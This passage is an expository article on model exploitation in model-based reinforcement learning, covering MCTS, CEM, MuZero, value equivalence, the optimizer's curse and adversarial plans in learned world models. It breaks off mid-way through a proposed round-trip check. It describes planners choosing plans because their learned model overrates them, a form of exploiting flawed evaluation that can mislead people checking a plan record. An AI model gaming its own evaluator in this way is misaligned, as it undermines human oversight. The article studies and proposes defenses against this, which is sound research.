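# Planners That Exploit Errors in Learned Dynamics Models

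## How does an agent plan with rules it has learned?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by predicting the results of different courses of action and comparing them. A chess program makes these predictions using the rules of chess, which programmers write into it. Nobody can write equally accurate rules for a robot arm, so engineers record what happens when the arm moves and fit a function, usually a neural network, to the recordings. The planner then uses the function as if it were the rules.

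Any function fitted in this way has errors. A planner that looks for the best predicted outcome can choose a plan only because the function predicts a better outcome than the plan would produce in reality. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It makes agents that plan perform worse. It also makes oversight harder, because a record of what a planner considered is less useful to a person checking it if the predictions in the record are false.

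### States, actions and values

Planning with learned rules is a topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes concisely. At each time step, the agent is in a *state* and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions according to a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in every state.

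For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. The state is the number of the robot's square, and the actions are a step left and a step right. Entering square 4 earns a reward of 10, entering square 0 earns 2, and either one ends the run. All other steps earn nothing.

The *discount factor*, γ, determines how the robot should weigh an early reward of 2 against a later reward of 10. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it for every step of delay. Suppose the robot stands on square 1 and γ is 0.9. One step left earns 2 at once, while three steps right earn 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so the robot should go right. If γ is 0.4, the same three steps are worth only 1.6, and the robot should go left. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is ten when γ is 0.9 and less than two when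 γ is 0.4.

The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from there on. Under the policy "always step right", with γ at 0.9, squares 1, 2 and 3 have the values 8.1, 9 and 10. A person can calculate these values by hand, but not those for Go or a video game, so agents there use a neural network that estimates values from experience and makes errors of its own.

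### Given and learned dynamics models

A *dynamics model* is a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. The rules of chess are a *given* dynamics model, and they are exact for every position, including those no one has ever reached. A program can use them to look twenty moves ahead and still predict the resulting board correctly.

A *learned* dynamics model carries no such guarantee. The robot in the corridor could learn one by wandering and recording what each step did. It would need six observations to complete the table, one for each of the two actions in each of the three squares where it can still act. An agent that sees camera images faces far more states than it could visit, so its network has to extrapolate from the recorded states to all the others. The coverage of these recordings depends on the *behaviour policy*, the policy the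 agent followed while collecting them. For example, a robot that has always stepped right has no evidence about stepping left.

If the agent observes images, an *encoder* first turns each one into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, and the dynamics model predicts the next vector from the current one. The encoder and dynamics model together make up a *world model*. To look several steps ahead, the agent *unrolls* the dynamics model, repeatedly feeding its output back in as input.

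*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) sorts planning methods by when they use the model. Decision-time planning uses it when the agent is choosing its next action, while background planning uses it earlier to improve a policy. In Dyna, the classic example of background planning, the model generates artificial experience and the agent trains on it using ordinary learning methods. Both kinds of planning can exploit errors in the model, but in background planning the error ends up in the policy, and there is no explicit plan in which to see it.

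### Tree search

Game programs have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions that the search reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades such programs tried every move, because one that looks harmless may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, instead uses sampling, searches mainly the promising branches and deliberately skips some moves.

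MCTS builds a *search tree*, whose root is the present state and whose branches are actions. The tree grows one node at a time, in passes that the literature calls simulations, although nothing happens in the real environment while they run. Each pass has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search picks an action, moves to the resulting state, picks again, and goes on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
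2. Expansion. It adds a new node there. The dynamics model supplies the state.
3. Evaluation. It estimates how good the new state is.
4. Backpropagation. It passes the estimate back up the path, and every branch on the path updates its average value and its count of visits.

The third step has changed most over the years. Classical programs play the game out from the new state, often with random moves, and use the result as the estimate, which is why *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) calls this step "simulation" or "play-out". Programs with neural networks get the estimate from a value network, and *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such programs, calls the step "evaluation".

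Where the search goes depends on the selection rule. The version in Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, picks the action *a* in state *s* with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value returned by earlier simulations that took action a from state s, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total over all actions from that state. P(s, a) is the *policy prior*, the probability that a policy network gives the action before any search. The factor c sets the weight of the second term; with the published constants, it stays between 1.25 and 1.29 over a search of 800 simulations. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior and shrinks with each visit to the action.

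In a made-up example of the rule, the root has three actions and the search has run 100 simulations. Values lie between 0 and 1, and an untried action starts with a value of 0.

| Action | Average value Q | Prior P | Visits N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.50 | 65 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 35 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| C | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The next simulation visits C for the first time. If the new state's estimated value is 0.3, C's total drops to about 0.68 and the search returns to A and B. If the estimate is 0.9, the total rises to about 1.28, and later simulations keep visiting C until its average falls. The search has no way to check whether the 0.9 is accurate. If C's prior had been 0.01, all 800 simulations could have run without visiting it, as long as A and B kept their averages.

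After the last simulation, the agent either plays the most visited action or picks one at random, weighted by visit count. A single estimate that happens to be high therefore has little effect on the choice unless further simulations support it.

### Sampling whole sequences of actions

Tree search suits problems with few possible moves. A robot arm whose joints can each take any torque within a range has infinitely many possible actions at every step. A common planner for such cases is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which works on whole sequences of actions instead of building a tree.

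Suppose the planner looks 20 steps ahead. CEM draws, say, 500 sequences of 20 actions from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each through the dynamics model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the 50 sequences with the highest totals, refits the distribution's mean and spread to those 50, and draws another 500. After a few rounds, the distribution has narrowed around sequences with high predicted rewards, and the planner returns the mean or the best sequence it has drawn.

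The agent then carries out only the first action of the planned sequence, observes where it has ended up and plans again from there. Repeating this cycle is called *model-predictive control*, which Hamrick and colleagues give as a classic case of decision-time planning. Replanning protects the agent from some of a learned model's errors. A false prediction about step 15 may never matter, because the agent will have replanned many times from fresh observations before it gets there. Replanning doesn't help when the false prediction makes the wrong first action look best. Basic CEM also has no policy prior, so its first samples can fall anywhere in the range of possible actions, including regions with no training data.

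### AlphaZero: search over given rules

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combines MCTS with a neural network and the exact rules of the game. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final outcome, *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The search uses the probabilities as its policy prior and *v* to evaluate new nodes. It computes every position in the tree from the rules.

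The network starts with random parameters and learns from games that the program plays against itself. For each move the program runs a search, which yields a distribution **π** over moves from the visit counts, and it picks its move from that distribution. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. Search normally plays better than the raw network, so training the network to match the search normally improves it, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

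The prior makes this search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, and did not lose any of their hundred games. Its network may well have misjudged some of those positions, but the search used the actual rules of chess, so it could not be wrong about which position followed each move.

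### MuZero: the same search without the rules

DeepMind's MuZero followed in 2019. It keeps the search and removes the rules from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues put three functions in their place, all of them parts of one neural network:

- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a latent state, which becomes the root of the tree. For Go the input is the last eight board positions; for Atari video games it is the last 32 frames of the screen and the actions that led to them.
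- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

To choose a move, MuZero first encodes the current situation with the representation function. In each simulation, it follows the selection rule above down to the edge of the search tree. There it calls the dynamics function once to create a new node and the prediction function once to evaluate it, then passes the predicted rewards and the value back up the path, discounted. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, where there are fewer actions to choose from. It then samples an action based on the visit counts, takes it in the real environment, and begins the next search by encoding the new observation.

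AlphaZero used the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero gets the legal moves from the environment only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree it relies only on its learned network, so the search can in principle include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

Training uses stored games. It takes a stretch of a game, encodes the observations at the start of it and unrolls the dynamics function for K = 5 steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At the start and after each step it compares the predictions with the record:

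loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0, 1, …, 5

Here rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the predicted reward, value and policy after k unrolled steps, and each ℓ measures the distance from a prediction to its target. The reward target uₖ is the reward the agent received at that step, and the policy target πₖ is the distribution the search produced there. The value target zₖ is the final result in board games. In Atari, zₖ is the sum of ten steps of real rewards and the search's value estimate at the tenth step, so part of the target comes from the model being trained.

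No term in this loss compares a latent state with anything. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". It need not match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw. They present this as a strength, because the network can use its capacity for whatever helps to predict rewards, values and policies, and can in effect make up its own rules. A position can enter the tree either encoded from a real observation or predicted from an earlier latent state, and the loss does not require the two vectors to agree so long as they yield the same predictions.

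The loss is also limited by its data. It tests the dynamics function only along actions the agent took, but the search compares these with actions the agent did not take.

In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without being given the rules. It also reached a median score of about 2,041 per cent of the human level on 57 Atari games. It beat R2D2, the previous best agent, on 42 of the games. R2D2 used no dynamics model.

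### Value equivalence

A model can be useful for planning without resembling its environment, and the usual explanation is *value equivalence*. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this through the Bellman update, the basic operation of value-based planning, which adds the expected reward for the next step to the discounted value of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent for chosen sets of policies and value estimates if the update gives the same result in both models.

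A year later, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, arrived at a simpler condition by letting the number of updates grow without limit. The value estimates drop out, and only a set of policies Π remains:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

The left side is the policy's value according to the model, and the right side is its value in the real environment. The model must therefore predict the correct total reward for each of these policies, whatever states it passes through on the way.

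The corridor shows that a value-equivalent model can still get the dynamics wrong. Suppose a model is correct except that when the robot steps right from square 1, it skips square 2 and lands on square 3, with a fictitious reward of −0.9. For the policy "always step right", with γ at 0.9, the predicted value of square 1 is −0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. This is exactly right, as are the values of the other squares, so the model is value equivalent to the corridor for this policy. If the policy changes only on square 2, so that the robot steps left there, a robot starting on square 1 in the real corridor moves between squares 1 and 2 forever and earns nothing. In the model, it never reaches square 2, so the model's predicted value for square 1 is still 8.1.

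Grimm and colleagues show the same freedom in a small grid world of four connected rooms. They trained a model to be value equivalent for all policies and traced the best policy through it. The path contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. The model was built so that these errors cancel out and its values still match those of the real grid.

Such a model is safe to plan with if Π contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), because the best policy in the model is then also the best in reality. If Π omits even one, this is no longer guaranteed, because the omitted policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give the wrong value for it.

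MuZero's training covers far less than the full set of policies and functions. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues interpreted it as covering many of both, and suggested that this might explain MuZero's strength. In 2021 they derived a narrower result. For a simplified form of MuZero's loss, and under a smoothness assumption, they showed that reducing the loss also reduces the value-equivalence error for one policy, the behaviour policy. They then added a loss term for a store of past policies and found a small but significant improvement on Atari, which suggests that the narrow coverage limits MuZero's performance. To improve on its current policy, a planner has to evaluate other policies, which the derivation doesn't cover. In work by He and colleagues, the model did become less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved further from the behaviour policy.

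## Why does search find the model's mistakes?

A planner does not meet the errors of its dynamics model at random, because it chooses plans by their predicted value. Let V(p) be the real value of a plan p, and e(p) the model's error on that plan. The planner has access only to their sum:

V̂(p) = V(p) + e(p)

The planner chooses p*, the plan with the highest predicted value V̂. Since V̂ is the plan's true value plus the prediction error e, choosing the highest V̂ partly selects for high error. As a result, e(p*) tends to be positive even if the errors average zero across all plans.

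### The optimizer's curse

The effect isn't specific to AI. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described it for decision analysts, who estimate what each of several alternatives is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero:

E[V̂(p*) − V(p*)] ≥ 0

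Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let p° be the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan p* has at least as high a predicted value as p°, because the planner preferred it, and at most as high a real value, because p° is the best. Therefore

V̂(p*) − V(p*) ≥ V̂(p°) − V(p°)

The right side is the error on one plan chosen without using the estimates. This error averages zero, so the left side averages zero or more.

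Smith and Winkler begin with three options that are all worth 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With four options the figure is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. According to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it is about 2 for 30 options.

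In these cases the disappointment doesn't reflect a bad choice, because all the options are equally good. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker can choose a worse option, but picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this last figure from 0.22 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after a consultant alerted them to the mistake. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the options' values spread apart, though with values of −3, 0 and 3 it is only 0.07.

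### A worked example

Rare but large errors can do much more damage. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and the model rates it correctly. Every other plan is worth 0. For each of these, the model has a 1% chance of rating it 15, which beats the good plan, and otherwise rates it correctly.

If there are ten plans, nine are worthless. The probability that none of the nine gets a 15 is 0.99⁹ = 0.914, so the planner has an 8.6% chance of picking a worthless plan. For n plans, the chance of picking a worthless one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

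| Plans compared | Chance of picking a worthless plan | Average predicted value of the chosen plan | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 13.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 15.0 | 0.0004 |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows, with an average error of 0.15 on a worthless plan. But as the planner searches more, the predicted value of the plan it chooses rises and the real value falls. With a better model, it takes more search for the problem to appear. If the error rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the planner would have to compare 1,000 plans instead of 100 before the chance of choosing a worthless plan reached 63%.

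How the errors are distributed matters as much as their average size. With normally distributed errors, the best-rated of 1,000 equally good options is overrated by only 3.2 standard deviations on average. A model that is accurate on nearly all plans but badly wrong on a few can have a lower average error than a model with normally distributed errors and still be more dangerous to search.

### Errors that plans share

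The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. They usually aren't in a learned model, because one function makes all the predictions. Two plans that pass through the same state share the function's error there.

At one extreme, the model has a 1% chance of overrating all the worthless plans together and otherwise overrates none. The chance that the planner chooses a worthless plan then stays at 1%, however many plans it compares. In an intermediate case, 999 worthless plans fall into nine groups of 111, and the model has an independent 1% chance of overrating each group as a whole. The chance of choosing a worthless plan is then 8.6%, as if the planner had compared only ten plans. This chance depends on how many separate errors the model could make across the plans, and a thousand near-copies of one plan add only one possible error.

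An error that raises the ratings of all plans equally doesn't change which plan is chosen. Smith and Winkler give the example of alternative ways to develop an oil field, which may all rest on the same estimate of how much oil is there. They expect this kind of positive correlation between errors to reduce the disappointment, and negative correlation to increase it.

Overrated plans can be easier to find when neighbouring plans share an error, because they form a region instead of isolated points. A few CEM samples in such a region can draw the next round of sampling towards it. Repeating the search with the same model doesn't help, because the errors remain until someone retrains the model.

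### What a smaller search costs

Comparing fewer plans limits the selection of errors, but a small search may miss the good plan. Suppose the planner in the example draws k of the 1,000 plans at random and picks the best-rated of those. It gets the reward of 10 only if its draw includes the good plan and the model overrates none of the others in the draw. The average real value is therefore

10 · (k/1,000) · 0.99ᵏ⁻¹

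This is 0.09 for k = 10, 0.37 for k = 100 and 0.0004 for k = 1,000. The planner does best with about 100 plans, though even then it rarely succeeds.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general bound with the same two sides. If a planner considers only a restricted set of policies, the real value it loses compared with the best policy of all is at most

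(best real value overall − best real value in the set) + 2 · (largest error in the value of any policy in the set)

Adding policies to the set never raises the first term and never lowers the second. The bound describes the worst case, so it does not prove that a larger search does worse on any given problem.

### Random, compounding and exploited error

A model can contain a lot of error that no planner exploits. With *random prediction error*, the model's predictions are too high about as often as they are too low. These errors tend to cancel out across a set of plans chosen without looking at the model's ratings.

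*Compounding error* arises when the model runs on its own predictions. A slightly wrong state becomes the next input, which may be unlike anything in the training data. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrates this with a game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired, gains 10 for a hit, and gains another 10 if the hit is in line with the target's moving bullseye. The model can predict everything perfectly except the bullseyes' movement, because it predicts the next image from the current one alone, and a single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving.

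A wrong bullseye leads to more serious errors, although it looks minor because the agent could still score by hitting the targets anywhere. The first one produces an image that the real game would never show. The model was not trained on such images, so it makes further mistakes on the next one, and within a few steps it predicts that the targets are likely to disappear. Talvitie considers the model essentially useless for planning, although no model of its type has a lower one-step error. Another model of the same type makes the same mistakes on real images but recovers when given a faulty one, and a planner can use it.

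One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the usefulness of a model. Talvitie also derives a bound on the error in a policy's predicted value over T steps:

value error ≤ M · Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · dₜ, for t = 1, …, T

M is the largest possible reward, and dₜ measures how far the model's predicted distribution of states and actions after t steps lies from the real one. A model that recovers from a mistake has a small dₜ at later steps. The usual bound uses one-step errors and allows for no recovery, so it in effect assumes the worst about everything that follows a wrong state. Physical robots have the same problem. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that the predicted and real paths can separate quickly after the robot touches something, even if the error in each step is small.

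This mechanism does not favour optimistic errors. In Shooter, the vanishing targets make the predicted rewards too low, so a planner would have little reason to spend points on bullets. An *exploited error* is one that raises a plan's rating enough for the planner to choose that plan. It may start as random scatter or build up as the model is unrolled. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how predictions that look accurate on average for one step can compound over many steps, distorting the value estimates enough for a policy to learn to exploit the distortions.

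Because of these differences, researchers need a different test for each problem. They can detect compounding error by fixing the plans in advance and checking whether predictions get worse with the number of steps. To detect exploitation, they have to examine the plans the planner chose and check whether the gap between predicted and real return widens as the optimizer gets stronger. A gap alone does not establish exploitation. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner predicted a return about 2 too high. The paper attributes this to its value function, which is deliberately fitted towards the upper end of the outcomes in the data. The gap was nearly the same for all planners, and there was no evidence that a hybrid planner using gradients exploited the model more than one that only sampled.

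### Why thin data attract the planner

Training fits a dynamics model to its recordings. Where recordings are dense, a large error raises the training loss, so training tends to remove it. Where there are none, the loss doesn't constrain the prediction. Arumugam and colleagues bound the error in a policy's value for simpler models, which estimate each transition's probability by counting. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of observations of each action in each state, so halving it takes four times as much data. It also grows with the square of the effective horizon.

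Ratings for plans with little data behind them have larger errors and so spread more widely, which makes the highest rating more likely to belong to one of these plans. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labelled exactly. The other nine contain 45 each, but their labels can be off by as much as 20. In the commenter's random draw, those labels were 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so five of the nine were above 50. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

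A planner can hardly avoid plans that the training data barely covers. With only two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences, and a thousand recorded runs cover at most 0.1% of them. Unrecorded sequences may still pass through states similar to recorded ones, but many won't.

A weak planner that tries a few variations on recorded behaviour will seldom reach a large model error, but a strong optimizer searches far more widely. If it uses gradients, it can also adjust the plan step by step to raise the predicted reward, so it does not have to find an overrated plan by chance. Ibarz and colleagues say that optimization finds parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic". They report that planning with learned models succeeded on their robots when the data covered a particularly broad range of states and actions, as this explanation suggests.

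### What averaging changes in tree search

MCTS averages the simulations through each branch rather than taking a plain maximum over plans, so a single overrated state has little influence. For example, if 19 simulations return 0.5 and one returns 0.9, the average is 0.52.

But the selection rule sends more visits to continuations that look good, so the search does not sample the branch evenly. Suppose a branch has two continuations, and simulations always return 0.4 from one and 0.9 from the other. With equal visits, the branch would average 0.65. If nine visits in ten go to the higher-rated continuation, the average is 0.85, and it approaches 0.9 as that share grows. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of an isolated error but does little to correct an overestimate that persists along a whole line of play.

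Another comment under the same essay argues for tree search because it can examine the most promising options more closely to check whether they are really that good. This holds for AlphaZero, whose deeper search reaches real positions that can show an earlier evaluation was too high. With a learned model, the search goes deeper into the model's own predictions. It may still find that a value estimate doesn't fit the predicted states that follow, but not that those states are wrong.

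Other features of MuZero's search reduce the selection effect. The policy prior concentrates visits on a few actions, and a search of 50 simulations evaluates only about 50 new states, far fewer than the hundreds of sequences that CEM may try in each round. In board games, the search also looks for the opponent's best replies, so it also selects errors that favour the opponent, which make a branch look worse to the agent.

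### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Researchers worried about trusting learned models before the problem had its present name. Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, observed that the simplest method plans as if the model were correct. To prevent catastrophic failures while a controller was still learning, he proposed using the model's uncertainty estimates. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) introduced a method for learning control tasks from a few trials, and called *model bias* one of the key problems of model-based reinforcement learning.

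That phrase locates the fault in the model. In 2018 Arumugam and colleagues used the term *planner overfitting* to draw attention to the planner's part in it. The term is an analogy to overfitting in supervised learning, where a program that chooses the best-fitting of too many hypotheses ends up fitting chance patterns in its training data. A planner that chooses the best of too many policies can likewise fit errors in its model.

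*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines *model exploitation* and credits the term to Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) and Janner and colleagues (2019). In 2020, Ibarz and colleagues already called it a well-known challenge, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that a learned model's inaccuracies are particularly problematic inside an optimization process. In model exploitation, the agent's own optimizer finds the errors during ordinary planning, whereas in an attack, an outsider deliberately feeds the system misleading inputs.

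## Does planning longer make plans worse?

Planning longer makes plans worse on some tasks. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed a planner's current plan after every iteration of its search. On Wall, a navigation task, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model's predicted cost for the plans kept falling over the 30 iterations of the standard search, so the plans were improving by the planner's own measure.

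### Executing the plan after every iteration

The world models in this experiment were released by other research groups, together with planners and test problems. Each problem gives the planner a starting point and an image of the goal. The *predicted cost* of a plan is the distance between the final latent state the model predicts for the plan and the latent state of the goal image. It replaces the predicted reward of the earlier examples, except that lower is better.

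In Wall and a similar task, TwoRoom, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. In a third task, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube to a target. The world model for Wall is DINO-WM, which uses a ready-made image encoder. The world model for TwoRoom and Cube is LeWM, which learns its encoder along with its dynamics model.

A plan consists of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the dynamics model predicts one latent state per block. The planner is CEM with its released settings. In each of 30 iterations, it samples 300 plans and keeps the best 30. Its plan is the mean of its sampling distribution. Tian and colleagues executed this mean after every iteration, always from the problem's starting point and without replanning. They then calculated the plan's *true cost*, the distance between the goal and the frame the simulator actually reached, again measured in latent states.

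Over the 30 iterations, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks. The true cost reached its lowest point early and then rose. On the two tasks other than Wall, success fell only slightly, from 68% at the best iteration to 64% at the last on Cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 of the plans sampled in a single iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans was also present in their true costs. At iteration 20, the figure was 44%. Early in a search, many candidates are plainly bad, and the model's ratings separate them from better ones. Once the bad ones are gone, model error accounts for most of the remaining differences in predicted cost, so the planner's choice depends mainly on that error.

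Sampling more plans per iteration also did not significantly improve success on any of the three tasks. With 900 plans instead of 300, success was 45% on Wall and 59% on Cube, slightly lower than before.

*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports two cases, in the same scene but with different models, where a planner failed its task after more updates to its plan, despite a lower predicted cost. In the first, the planner completed the task after 4 updates, with a predicted cost of 19.7, but failed after 8 or 12, with a cost of 10.3. In the second, it succeeded after 4 or 8 updates, with a cost of 21.7, and failed after 12, with a cost of 7.5. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. The paper also lists possible causes other than a faulty dynamics model, including decisions made later in the run and the way the cost measures distance.

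### How often the final plan loses a solved problem

An adversarial example is an image adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels it. Tian and colleagues made one, a mosaic of coloured blocks that a standard classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. By analogy, they call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. A plan that does reach the goal is *genuine*.

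An earlier paper by Boney and colleagues had shown a single case in which the real return fell as planning went on. To find out how often this happens, Tian and colleagues defined the *adversarial rate* of a planner:

adversarial rate = (problems that some iteration's plan solved and the final plan fails) / (problems that some iteration's plan solved)

They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These include a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). MPPI also samples plans in rounds, but weights the samples by their predicted cost.

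| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
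| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The losses depended heavily on the task. With the same planner, DINO-WM lost half its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place.

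The rate is a demanding standard because it compares the final plan with the best of 30 attempts. On Cube, CEM solved 152 problems in at least one iteration, about 136 in its best single iteration and 127 in its last. The final plans therefore failed on 25 problems that an earlier iteration had solved, but stopping every search at the best single iteration would have solved only about nine more. On Wall, the same three figures are 122, about 83 and 58, so stopping at the best single iteration would have solved about 25 more.

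Tian and colleagues reduced the TwoRoom model's prediction error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012 by recalculating some statistics inside its network. CEM's adversarial rate on that model nevertheless rose from 7% to 10%.

### Failing plans look normal to the model

A planner could discard adversarial plans if it could recognise them. Tian and colleagues looked for a score that would identify these plans. They tested candidate scores on problems that CEM had already solved, where each later plan either still works or has turned adversarial. They judged each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

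| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest single action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Predicted cost can't identify adversarial plans because the planner makes it low for every plan. Novelty scores, which measure how much the predicted states differ from the training data, can also miss these plans because the planner chooses actions that make the predicted end resemble the goal image, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, the predicted end of every adversarial plan but one was as close to the training data as a real frame is. On Cube, this was true of 95% of adversarial plans.

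On Wall, the actions are a slightly better sign that a plan is adversarial, because adversarial plans include unusually large ones. Clipping every sampled action to the range found in the training data reduced the adversarial rate from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom and from 52% to 37% on Wall. The rate on Cube stayed at 16%, where only 3% of actions were out of range to begin with. The failing plans on Cube combine ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts, and limiting individual actions can't exclude those sequences.

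### The labelling error behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced DINO-WM's failures on Wall to a fault in its training data. In the recorded camera frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the positions stored with the frames show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same contradiction.

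As a result, the model predicts that an action will move the agent only half as far as it does in the simulator. If the goal is 10 units away, actions that add up to 10 reach it exactly in the model's prediction, but in the simulator they move the agent 20 units. The planner finds these oversized actions because they lower the predicted cost.

Retraining the model briefly on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. In a test on 50 problems, CEM succeeded on 84% after this retraining but only 42% after the same retraining with the original labels, so the improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the extra training.

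The steepest decline in the study therefore depends on a fixable data error, so it is a poor guide to how much damage long searches do in general. It is still a clear case of exploitation, because the planner found a fault that the usual accuracy test had missed. Planners can also lose a large share of their solved problems without a known labelling error. On Reacher, where an arm has to reach a target, LeWM's planner lost 47%.

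### The round-trip check

The remedy that Tian and colleagues propose compares a plan with its own prediction. If the model predicts that a block of actions moves the agent from one state to another, then that change of state should be one that such actions normally cause. The check works as follows:

1. Before any planning, a small network trains on the recordings. It receives two real latent states that lie one block apart and learns to output the sum of the five actions between them. A network that works backwards from states to actions is called an *inverse-dynamics model*.
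2. During the search, the dynamics model unrolls each candidate plan as usual.
3. The small network receives each pair of consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them.
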